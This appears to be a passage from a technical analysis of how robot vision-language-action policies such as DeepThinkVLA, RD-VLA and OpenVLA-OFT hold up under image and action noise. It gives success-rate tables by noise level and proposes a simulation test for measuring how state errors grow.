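DeepThinkVLA succeeds almost three times as often as RD-VLA, although their average changes are nearly the same, at about 0.9. DeepThinkVLA also does better with a change of 0.37 caused by image noise than with a change of 0.24 added directly to its commands. Some of the 0.37 change is probably harmless. For example, if the robot reaches for the cup half a second later than in the clean episode, the actions differ at many steps even though neither run contains an error.

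Failure can also cause action change, because a robot that has dropped an object will act differently from the clean episode for the rest of the run. This could explain part of the −0.67 correlation between action change and success.

Action noise gives a cleaner test because the experimenter sets its size. Trinh and colleagues report that success drops sharply between σ = 0.1, where all three models still succeed in at least 76% of episodes, and σ = 0.5, where none exceeds 9%. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT at two noise levels in between.

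| Action noise σ | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.5% | 90.8% | 86.7% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52.3% |
| 0.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 20.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | not tested |

The two studies differ in their details, but together they suggest that success declines steadily rather than abruptly, with about half the episodes failing at 0.2. RD-VLA recovers from random action errors almost as well as the other models, so its collapse under image noise probably comes from larger or more consistent action errors rather than a general inability to correct them.

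A noise level of 0.1 isn't a safe action tolerance, because independent errors partly cancel. If actions are displacements and nothing corrects them, 300 independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically add up to 0.1 × √300 = 1.7, while a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 30 over the same number of steps. An adversarial perturbation or a slightly shifted camera can produce errors that all point the same way.

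Measuring the growth of state errors directly would avoid these ambiguities. One could start two simulated runs from the same state with the same random numbers, move the arm by 1 mm in one, and record the distance between the states at every step. If the distance shrinks, the policy is correcting the error. Repeating the test at several points in a task would show where the policy fails to correct errors, for example just before a grasp.
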